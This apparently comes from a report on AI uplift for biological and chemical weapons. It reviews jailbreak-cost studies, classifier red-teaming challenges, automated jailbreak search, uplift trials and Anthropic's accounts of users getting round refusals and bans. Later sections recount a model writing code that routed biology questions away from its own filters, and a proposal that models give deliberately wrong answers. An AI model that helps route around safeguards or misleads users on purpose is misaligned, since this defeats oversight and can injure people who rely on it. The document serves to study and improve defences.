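Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing. It also said its models have a high refusal rate for such requests. This may well be true, since Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design benchmark. But a model can refuse nearly all direct requests and still comply when a user finds one way around its refusals. Kimi's files are also public, so Moonshot can fix its own service but not the copies that other people already run.

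### How much work a bypass takes

A long project needs many answers, so an attacker would rather find one method that gets most forbidden questions past a filter than start again for each question. Testers call such a method a universal jailbreak. The effort needed to find one is a better guide to a safeguard's strength than the fact that someone broke it.

FAR.AI measured this effort in money. Its release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The attacks used more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

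Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 testing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. If the attempts were independent, 1,500 failures in a row mean the true success rate of attacks like these is probably below 0.2 percent. A different kind of attack could still work, and FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard.

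Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 percent. An amateur would probably do worse than FAR.AI's experts, unless he found a ready-made jailbreak that someone else had published.

Anthropic has published more than most companies about the filters that protect its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. In two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, this version blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use.

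An improved version raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computing power. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. The 3,000 hours that people often quote with these figures were spent testing the impractical prototype. When Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

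In that public challenge, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours. The total exaggerates how hard the filter was to break, because each of the four winners needed a week at most. A company has to worry about the most skilled person who tries and how quickly that person's method spreads, and the average participant's failure is little protection against either.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier filters checked the answer without the question, so they could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. The new ones check both together. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computation, which keeps the added computation to about 1 percent. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The system blocked 0.05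 percent of ordinary traffic.

The rate of false blocks looks tiny because most people never ask a chatbot about dangerous biology. Even restrictions on biologists as severe as those on Fable 5 at its launch would barely raise a rate calculated over all traffic. The company also measured its own product, though the public challenge shows that it is willing to publish a defeat.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. But jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. For biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A specialist could still do this in about one working day, but most people who want to misuse a chatbot are not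 specialists in jailbreaking.

Automation could lower the required skill again. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search triggers many blocks before it succeeds, so the researchers recommend that companies also monitor patterns across many requests. A company that ignores a burst of blocked requests from one account would lose most of its filter's protection against such an attack. Filters can also weaken during long attacks by people. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers GPT-6.2 Astra and other recent models, and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained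 pressure.

Even so, the best filters have made bypasses harder, though only in a narrow area. Anthropic (2025) said the protections it activated with Claude Opus 4 narrowly targeted certain weapons-related tasks.

### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack proves that a failure exists and puts an upper limit on the time or money needed to find it. If the institute's experts broke a model in seven hours, people with the same skill and access can do it in seven hours or less. An unsuccessful search proves much less. FAR.AI spent $14,200 without finding a jailbreak, which sets a lower limit on the cost of its own method but not of a better one. A single success can therefore overturn a conclusion based on thousands of hours of failed attempts, as it did in Anthropic's public challenge.

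The success rate in a red-team test doesn't measure how often real users succeed. Testers choose the requests, often deliberately difficult ones, and keep trying because their job is to find failures. Someone who means harm may give up after the first refusal, or may keep trying for months with no set budget. To estimate how often real users succeed, a company would have to study their conversations, including those that no filter flagged.

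Checking whether an answer is correct requires a different kind of test. The CCDH and CNN researchers recorded whether a chatbot helped, and Mindgard recorded whether it would discuss a subject, so neither had to find out whether the advice would work. The biologists could judge the science on paper, but a procedure that looks right to an expert may still fail in a laboratory, and nobody outside a secure facility should try it.

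An answer can also be correct but give the user nothing new. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale that takes this into account, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale covers attacks on computer systems and scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 for the capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added capability matters most. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores 0 for capability, even if it embarrasses the company.

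The forum is still taking comments on the draft scale and advises against relying on it yet. The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools on the market, not with what a particular user knows or can do. A map of a school would score 0 because anyone can find one online. A criminal with no training may gain a lot from an answer that adds nothing for a professional. Even so, using the scale would have made several of this year's headlines more modest.

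Red-teamers look for answers that a chatbot should have refused. If a tester asked Claude fifty questions about floor space, air flow and staffing and got fifty sound answers, the tester would report no failures.

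## Trials of what people achieve with a chatbot's help

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a chatbot's answers, whereas a red-team test ends once the tester has an answer. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and set them all the same tasks. Some can use a chatbot and the internet, and the rest only the internet. If the researchers assign the groups at random, a large enough difference between their results is probably due to the chatbot.

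### How to state the result, and the group that is usually missing

Researchers can report uplift in several ways. Let p be the share of people who succeed with the chatbot and q the share who succeed without it. Then

difference = p − q

ratio = p / q

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The choice of measure can change which result looks bigger. In an invented example, a chatbot raises success on a hard task from 10 to 20 percent and on an easier one from 50 to 75 percent. The hard task has the larger ratio (2 against 1.5), but the easier one has the larger difference (25 points against 10) and the larger odds ratio (3 against 2.25). A headline like "twice as likely" means little unless the reader also knows the success rate without AI.

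To find out whether safeguards help, a trial needs a third group. One group uses only the internet, one uses the chatbot as the public gets it, and one uses the same chatbot with its safeguards removed. The share of the uplift that the safeguards prevent is then

(score without safeguards − score with safeguards) / (score without safeguards − score with internet only)

Anthropic's two-day trial of bioweapon planning gives two of these three numbers. Participants scored 63 percent with an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet. The missing number is the score with the ordinary, safeguarded version. If that score had been 30 percent, the safeguards would have prevented 33 of the 38 points of uplift, or 87 percent. They would have prevented only 3 points, or 8 percent, if it had been 60 percent.

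Cost is probably one reason trials leave out the group that uses the ordinary version of the chatbot, since a third group makes a trial about 50% larger. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, calls uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". The ethical limits are severe here because researchers cannot let volunteers attempt the real task.

### Novices with written and computer-based tasks

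Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices with AI models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which took place entirely on computers and used eight sets of biosecurity-related biology tasks. Ten people from outside science and engineering, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through the written sets over two months. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer-based tasks. Each usually did one task, either with AI or without it.

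The people with AI could switch among several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had up to an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly presents the 4.16 as a direct comparison of accuracy. The improvement is still large, though novices with AI got most of the tasks wrong.

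The question format partly explains the low scores. In several sets, participants had to pick all the true statements from a list, and one wrong choice made the whole answer wrong. On a test about fixing failed virology experiments, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, they scored 10.4 percent without AI and 41.3 percent with it.

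Those scores were also higher than those of the experts, who had the internet but no AI and scored 22.2 and 31.0 percent on the same two tests. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, which could explain some of the novices' lead. On a molecular biology test, the experts still scored higher, at 32.5 percent compared with the novices' 25.3 percent.

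The novices often made the AI's answers worse. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of the novices who had AI. The novices would often have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged. About half of the participants' reflections on working with AI expressed doubt about which model to believe, and participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time with AI and 35 percent without. A novice planning a plant would have the same trouble recognizing a confident but wrong answer about ventilation, with no answer key to check it against.

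AI gave no clear benefit on one of the eight sets, the 13-hour virology design task, where people scored 53.4 percent with AI and 58.2 percent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two groups scored about the same because everyone received the most important research paper at the start. If so, much of the AI's value on the other sets came from finding and explaining the right material, and the covert producer would gain less from a chatbot if he already owned a good engineering handbook. But the evidence for this is weak, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

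The trial has other weaknesses. Ten people produced the results on six of the eight sets, so one or two unusually skilled users could have shifted them. Participants also knew whether they had AI. Most of those on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and anyone could stop after making no progress for a while. These terms removed the temptation to cheat but may also have led people without AI to give up early on questions they could have answered.

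### What the 89.6 percent counts

The models kept their safeguards during the trial. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use-relevant information despite safeguards". This sounds like a survey result, but none of the questions that Zhang and colleagues list is about safeguards.

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The researchers suggested topics, including any time the AI had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. A language model then labeled these reflections. One label was for people who reported struggling with refusals or safety filters, and 10.4 percent of participants received it at least once. The other 89.6 percent includes anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it, and anyone who never asked a question that a safeguard would block.

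The denominator is also unclear. The paper gives it as 57 participants, but every share reported for the AI group matches a whole number out of 77. That would mean 8 of 77 got the label. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, for example once for each set of tasks. The language model gave another label, "LLM refusal", to 24.7 percent of the AI group and 22.1 percent of the control group, which had no chatbot that could refuse. Either that label doesn't mean what its name suggests, or the model applied it unreliably.

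There is better evidence that some safeguards were active. When the researchers ran four models on the 13-hour task without human help, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant refused by one of those models could have asked another through the same interface. The lack of complaints might therefore mean that people got round refusals by switching models, or that most of the tasks never triggered one. Either would count against the safeguards, but the remedies differ. Companies could address the first by raising the weakest models' safeguards to the standard of the best. The second is more like the case of the plant, where the safeguards have no reason to object to the questions.

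Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. The trial can't support so strong a claim, because no participants used the models with the safeguards off. The results would look the same even if the safeguards had halved the help participants got from the models.

They also argue that a plausible but wrong answer is often more effective than a refusal, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer wastes time on it. They give no figures for this. The tactic might work against someone whom a company has already identified as an attacker. It would be reckless for the plant, because the system can't tell the two planners apart, and the owner might install a fan based on a deliberately false figure.

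### Novices in a laboratory

Similar models helped much less when people had to work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone, and everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI.

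Over 39 sessions of four hours each, participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that could not produce a dangerous virus. They told participants what to achieve but gave no technical help, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

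The researchers' preregistered main measure of success was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from a cut in the success rate of about three quarters to more than a doubling.

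The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting one that tripled them. The trial is much better evidence that the work is hard for novices than that AI doesn't help.

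The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They chose this analysis after the main results turned out to be uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all.

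Cell growing showed the clearest sign of a benefit. With AI, 68.8 percent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7 against 62.5 percent), but leaving out the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

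The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first orders sooner than people without it but got them right about equally often. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, and its heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had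 helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

Safeguards can't explain the low success rate in this trial, because the models ran without safety classifiers. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show whether they would have made any difference. The obstacles were the laboratory work itself and the AI's mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have an interest in the result, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. Registering the main outcome in advance also left little room to steer the result.

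### Why the two trials disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Written questions and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Main result | Accuracy across the tasks | Completion of three laboratory tasks |
| Success without AI (%) | About 5 | 6.6 |
| Success with AI (%) | Just over 17 | 5.2 |
| Safeguards | On | Filters off |

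Model quality probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since both trials used mainly the same generation of models. Safeguards would be expected to reduce uplift, but the trial with the filters off found less of it.

The kind of task explains more of the difference in results. A model can answer a multiple-choice question alone, and on most of the question sets the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. In about 80 percent of cases, people in the AI group were labelled as having asked a model for the answer at least once, and they could score well by copying it. In the laboratory, a person had to turn each answer into an action, notice when something had gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the chatbot to help.

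The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required the same person to succeed at three tasks. More than half of Hong's participants grew cells, but only about one in 17 completed all three tasks. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent steps would complete them all only one time in eight. A real project has far more than three steps, and small improvements at each one can compound into a large improvement overall, provided that no step is impossible for the person.

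The two headline figures, 4.16 and 1.42, would be closer, though still not equal, if they used the same measure. The first is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. When success is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the matching ratio of rates. For cell growing, for example, the ratio of rates is about 1.25 but the odds ratio is about 1.8.

The review mentioned above also compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on cell growing. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, so their trial provides little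 evidence about trained users.

The first trial resembles planning the plant, and the second resembles building it. A chatbot would probably help the covert producer a lot in working out what his plant needs. It would help him less in getting a process to run, and the laboratory trial suggests he would struggle with that even if no filter ever blocked him.

### Trials run by the developers

Trials can help AI companies determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Few companies have published such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. It appears to leave out older work, since Hong and colleagues cite a planning study that OpenAI published in 2024.

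The trial on the institute's list is the planning trial with Claude Opus 4. Each group had only eight to ten people. The consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed list of the steps needed to acquire a weapon. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at an uplift of 2.8 times. Opus 4 reached 2.53, and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, reached 1.70.

With groups this small, the exact ratio could easily have been different. If the people without AI had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the same score for Opus 4 would have met the threshold. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If that group had scored 40 percent, even perfect plans from the other group would have given an uplift of only 2.5. Anthropic evidently didn't treat the ratio as decisive, because it gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, saying it could no longer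 rule out the need for them.

The score also measures something much easier to achieve than success. If Deloitte had counted only workable plans, as Hong and colleagues counted only finished tasks, nobody would have passed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't easily use such scores to estimate how much a real attacker would be helped over several months. It doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and testers have to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

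In the same assessment, Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity spent three days questioning two versions of the model, the standard one and a "helpful-only" one that lacked the usual training to refuse. This comes close to the missing comparison between a model with and without safeguards. But Anthropic's summary gives a single verdict for both versions, that they substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process and also made errors that would stop many attackers. The summary leaves out how much less the standard version helped.

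Anthropic hasn't repeated the planning trial on its strongest models. It already applies the stronger safeguards to them, so it saves this expensive test for weaker models that may or may not need those safeguards. That makes sense for deciding which safeguards to apply, but the public has no current figure for how much the best models help a novice with such a plan.

The company has run other trials with stronger models. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one in virology. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent. Plans made with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those made with Claude Opus 4.6, so they were closer to workable but still far from it.

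### What the thresholds mean

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which outside reviewers explain in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy a known weapon. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons and depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up.

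Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 and its companion model Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that they fell short of CB-2, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of their June 2026 system card. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, to be of limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, though it is somewhat uncertain about this.

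These statements describe what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards. People sometimes mistake them for claims about the product the public uses. Reaching CB-1 is a reason to add filters, but it doesn't show whether the filters work. Evidence of how well they work comes mostly from red-teaming.

The company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also wants to sell that model. The outside reviewers urge Anthropic to enlarge its tests with human participants, develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help most when a model is near a threshold, where a group of eight or ten people is too small to show whether the model has crossed it.

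A trial by another developer shows how much the comparison group matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of the company's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, but no participant knew which model they had. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.

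Anyone can download Kimi K3, so comparing Beam with it is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam adds to an existing danger. But Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which the comparison can't show, because both models could be much more helpful than the internet. Only a trial that included a group with the internet and no AI could test that. Reflection also says that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was an outlier. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

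### Chemistry and engineering

All the trials in this section tested biology. None asked participants to work with industrial chemicals or plan a building, and there seems to be no published uplift trial in chemistry. The developers' documents also focus more on biology. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an uplift trial under biology but covers chemical risks in less than a page. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had two specialists red-team the model to assess chemical risk.

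The results in biology may not carry over to an industrial plant. Growing cells takes practice, and beginners get little warning before it fails. Much of a plant's design consists of calculations and rules that engineers wrote down long ago, which is closer to the written tasks where AI helped most. But the internet may already help someone planning a plant more than it helped the control group in virology, which would leave less for a chatbot to add.

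A trial could safely test whether refusals work, because most of the questions about a production plant are the same whether its product is legal or not. Researchers would divide volunteers with no engineering background into three groups and have them plan a small plant for a legal product. All three groups would have handbooks and the internet, but one would also have an ordinary chatbot and another would have the same chatbot with its safeguards removed. Experienced engineers would then grade the plans without knowing who wrote them, and count the mistakes that could injure someone.

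The gap between the first two groups would show how much an ordinary chatbot helps both the owner and the covert producer. The gap between the second and third would show how much of that help the safeguards block. This second gap would probably be close to zero, since agents in DecompBench refused few tasks once testers had split them into harmless-looking parts. However, the volunteers would hand in written plans, so the trial wouldn't measure the hands-on skill that also mattered in at least one historical weapons programme.

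## What AI companies have seen users do

Participants in trials and red-team tests work on assigned tasks. To learn what people choose to do with chatbots, outsiders depend on the companies, which hold the conversations and rarely publish anything about them. One detailed exception is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic knows of no earlier case in which a private company published evidence that people may have misused its service to develop biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal had reported in July on ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons.

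Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it says they are not typical. The cases can show that something happened, but not how often.

### Five research projects

The five biological cases involve working scientists who got around the controls that keep Claude out of certain countries. In every case, Anthropic closed the accounts it found. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists.

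| Project | What the filter did | Help from Claude before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Blocked every exchange about it | None on the application | Operator regained access within days |
| Planning of bird flu experiments | Kept the work off stronger models | Weeks of planning, analysis and editing | No return reported |
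| Grant application on poxviruses | Let it through | A complete draft in about an hour | No return reported |
| Venom database and software for designing related molecules | Hardly intervened | Work on the database and software | No return reported |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Hardly intervened | Research and progress reports | No return reported |

In the first case, in May 2026, the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians who planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate, even though the filter had already blocked every exchange.

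The bird flu researcher got much further, exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The models helped with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis, deciding which experiments to run first, and writing. Anthropic believes its filters forced the researcher onto these models. That is consistent with its February list of safeguards, in which Haiku 4.5 had no real-time classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the researcher tried a stronger model first, so price or habit could also explain the choice.

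Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and far less than a stronger model would have given. That is plausible for models of this class, though nobody outside the company can check it. The plan was at an early stage, but labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had the virus. The case also weakens the argument that a long project gives a safeguard many chances to catch someone, because the researcher's work went on for weeks despite thousands of such chances.

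A stronger model, Opus 5, drafted the whole poxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The filter didn't block it because the stated aim was benign, although the findings could also help someone who wanted a more dangerous virus. A user whom the filter on Claude Fable 5 sends back to Opus 5 loses some capability but can evidently still get a full research proposal written.

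In the last two cases, the filter was working as Anthropic had designed it, to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Some of the compounds could become painkillers or antidepressants, and others could become poisons. One of the users asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in quarterly progress reports, which could have been an attempt to hide something or ordinary confidentiality in a state programme.

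Anthropic banned both accounts in May for using Claude from an unsupported country. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, so Anthropic would have needed another reason to act. The company concludes that a filter can't allow beneficial research of this kind while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably detect a user's intent. Anthropic now considers trusted access programmes the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

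### After a refusal or a ban

The first grant application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's developers treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance for their customers and built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Users can also switch models by hand after a refusal, but this switch was automatic, so the scientist may not have noticed the refusal. Anthropic doesn't report what the other models answered, so the scientist could have received an equally good answer or a much worse one.

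After its investigation in May, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The developers then routed biology questions to more permissive models and wrote a software test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Routing code contains no biology, so a biology filter does not block it. Meanwhile, the virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its results. The filter had completely blocked the application, but the same company's models were soon helping the project again.

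The ban still forced the operator to open new accounts and take the most sensitive questions elsewhere, possibly to weaker models. But losing a few days matters little to a research project that lasts months or years. Identity checks would make new accounts harder to open, and Anthropic says it will need evidence of its users' identities and enough stored data to notice misuse.

The lack of stored data was a problem in this case because the platform's customers used Claude under a "zero data retention" arrangement, which leaves Anthropic no record of their conversations. Much of what Anthropic knows about the platform seems to come from accounts that the platform's developers used outside this arrangement. Anthropic still offers the arrangement. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a new system is ready. That system will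 store the data on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and Anthropic claims it will protect privacy just as well while still preventing misuse.

### Thirty-five research efforts

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states, and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harmful as well as beneficial use, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

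The figure also doesn't give a rate for Claude's users in general, because the search covered only activity linked to those institutions. It doesn't mean there are more than 400 new efforts a year either, because a project that runs for a year would turn up in every monthly search.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five cases meant harm. The scientists may not even know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A chatbot that asked such a researcher why they needed the information could get an honest but wrong answer.

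In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced." Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution because missing a real plot could have severe consequences. The headline overstates the evidence, since the filter completely blocked only one application. In the other four cases, Claude had already helped by the time the company closed the accounts. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers persistently get around its controls, not as a sign that Claude is about to enable an attack.

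The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified." The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check an account without names or places. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions, which favour the vetting programmes it is building. But it had little reason to invent the details that embarrass it, such as Opus 5 writing the poxvirus application in an hour and Claude writing code to route questions away from itself.

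The cases are weaker evidence about uplift. Anthropic describes help that ranged from organising documents to speeding up research, but it can't know what the same people would have achieved without Claude. A virologist can write a grant application unaided, so the main gain may have been time. The published uplift trials can't settle this either, because they mostly recruited novices. Some specialists quoted by Ynetnews think chatbots could be especially dangerous when trained scientists use them. In all five of Anthropic's cases, such people got help with their research, though the only help reported in the first was editing.

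### Weapons engineering in many sessions

Six other cases in the report concern conventional weapons and are more like planning an industrial plant. Three took place in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the groups used Claude to develop software for weapons and split the work across many sessions to conceal what they were building. They were dividing up real tasks, unlike the invented ones that a language model divided up for DecompBench.

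The group in Yemen was writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each its own job. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. It doesn't give the percentage blocked, which would show better than a benchmark how well safeguards work against a determined group.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But by the time Anthropic banned it, the group had used Claude to build simulation tools that run offline, which it could keep using after losing access.

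In these four cases, the users already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware. Claude probably let them work faster and with fewer programmers. That helps a weapons programme, but it is different from making a novice capable of running one. Two of the cases also show the limits of monitoring accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team working on a drone swarm, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A Chinese user building targeting software ran a private model alongside Claude, and no company could monitor its use.

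A purchasing case most resembles the covert producer's situation. A Russia-based user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, looked for goods with both civilian and military uses and for foreign intermediaries who could supply them. The user asked Claude to search for suppliers and to draft tender documents and requests for price quotes. Anthropic calls such activity particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane. A question about air flow looks mundane in the same way.

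But this user also had Claude write briefings to a superior that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Connecting a briefing with the requests for quotes would have given a safeguard strong evidence of their purpose. A more careful user would keep the briefings out of the chatbot, leaving only the mundane requests. Users that careful are also less likely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases probably make covert projects look easier to recognise than they are.

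Anthropic says internal investigations, rather than an automatic block, uncovered all four weapons development cases. It has since added filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives. These should catch more requests that mention a weapon, but they are unlikely to catch a request for a price quote.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons

A Wall Street Journal investigation found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they had been coming in since then, so the count could cover a few months or a full year.

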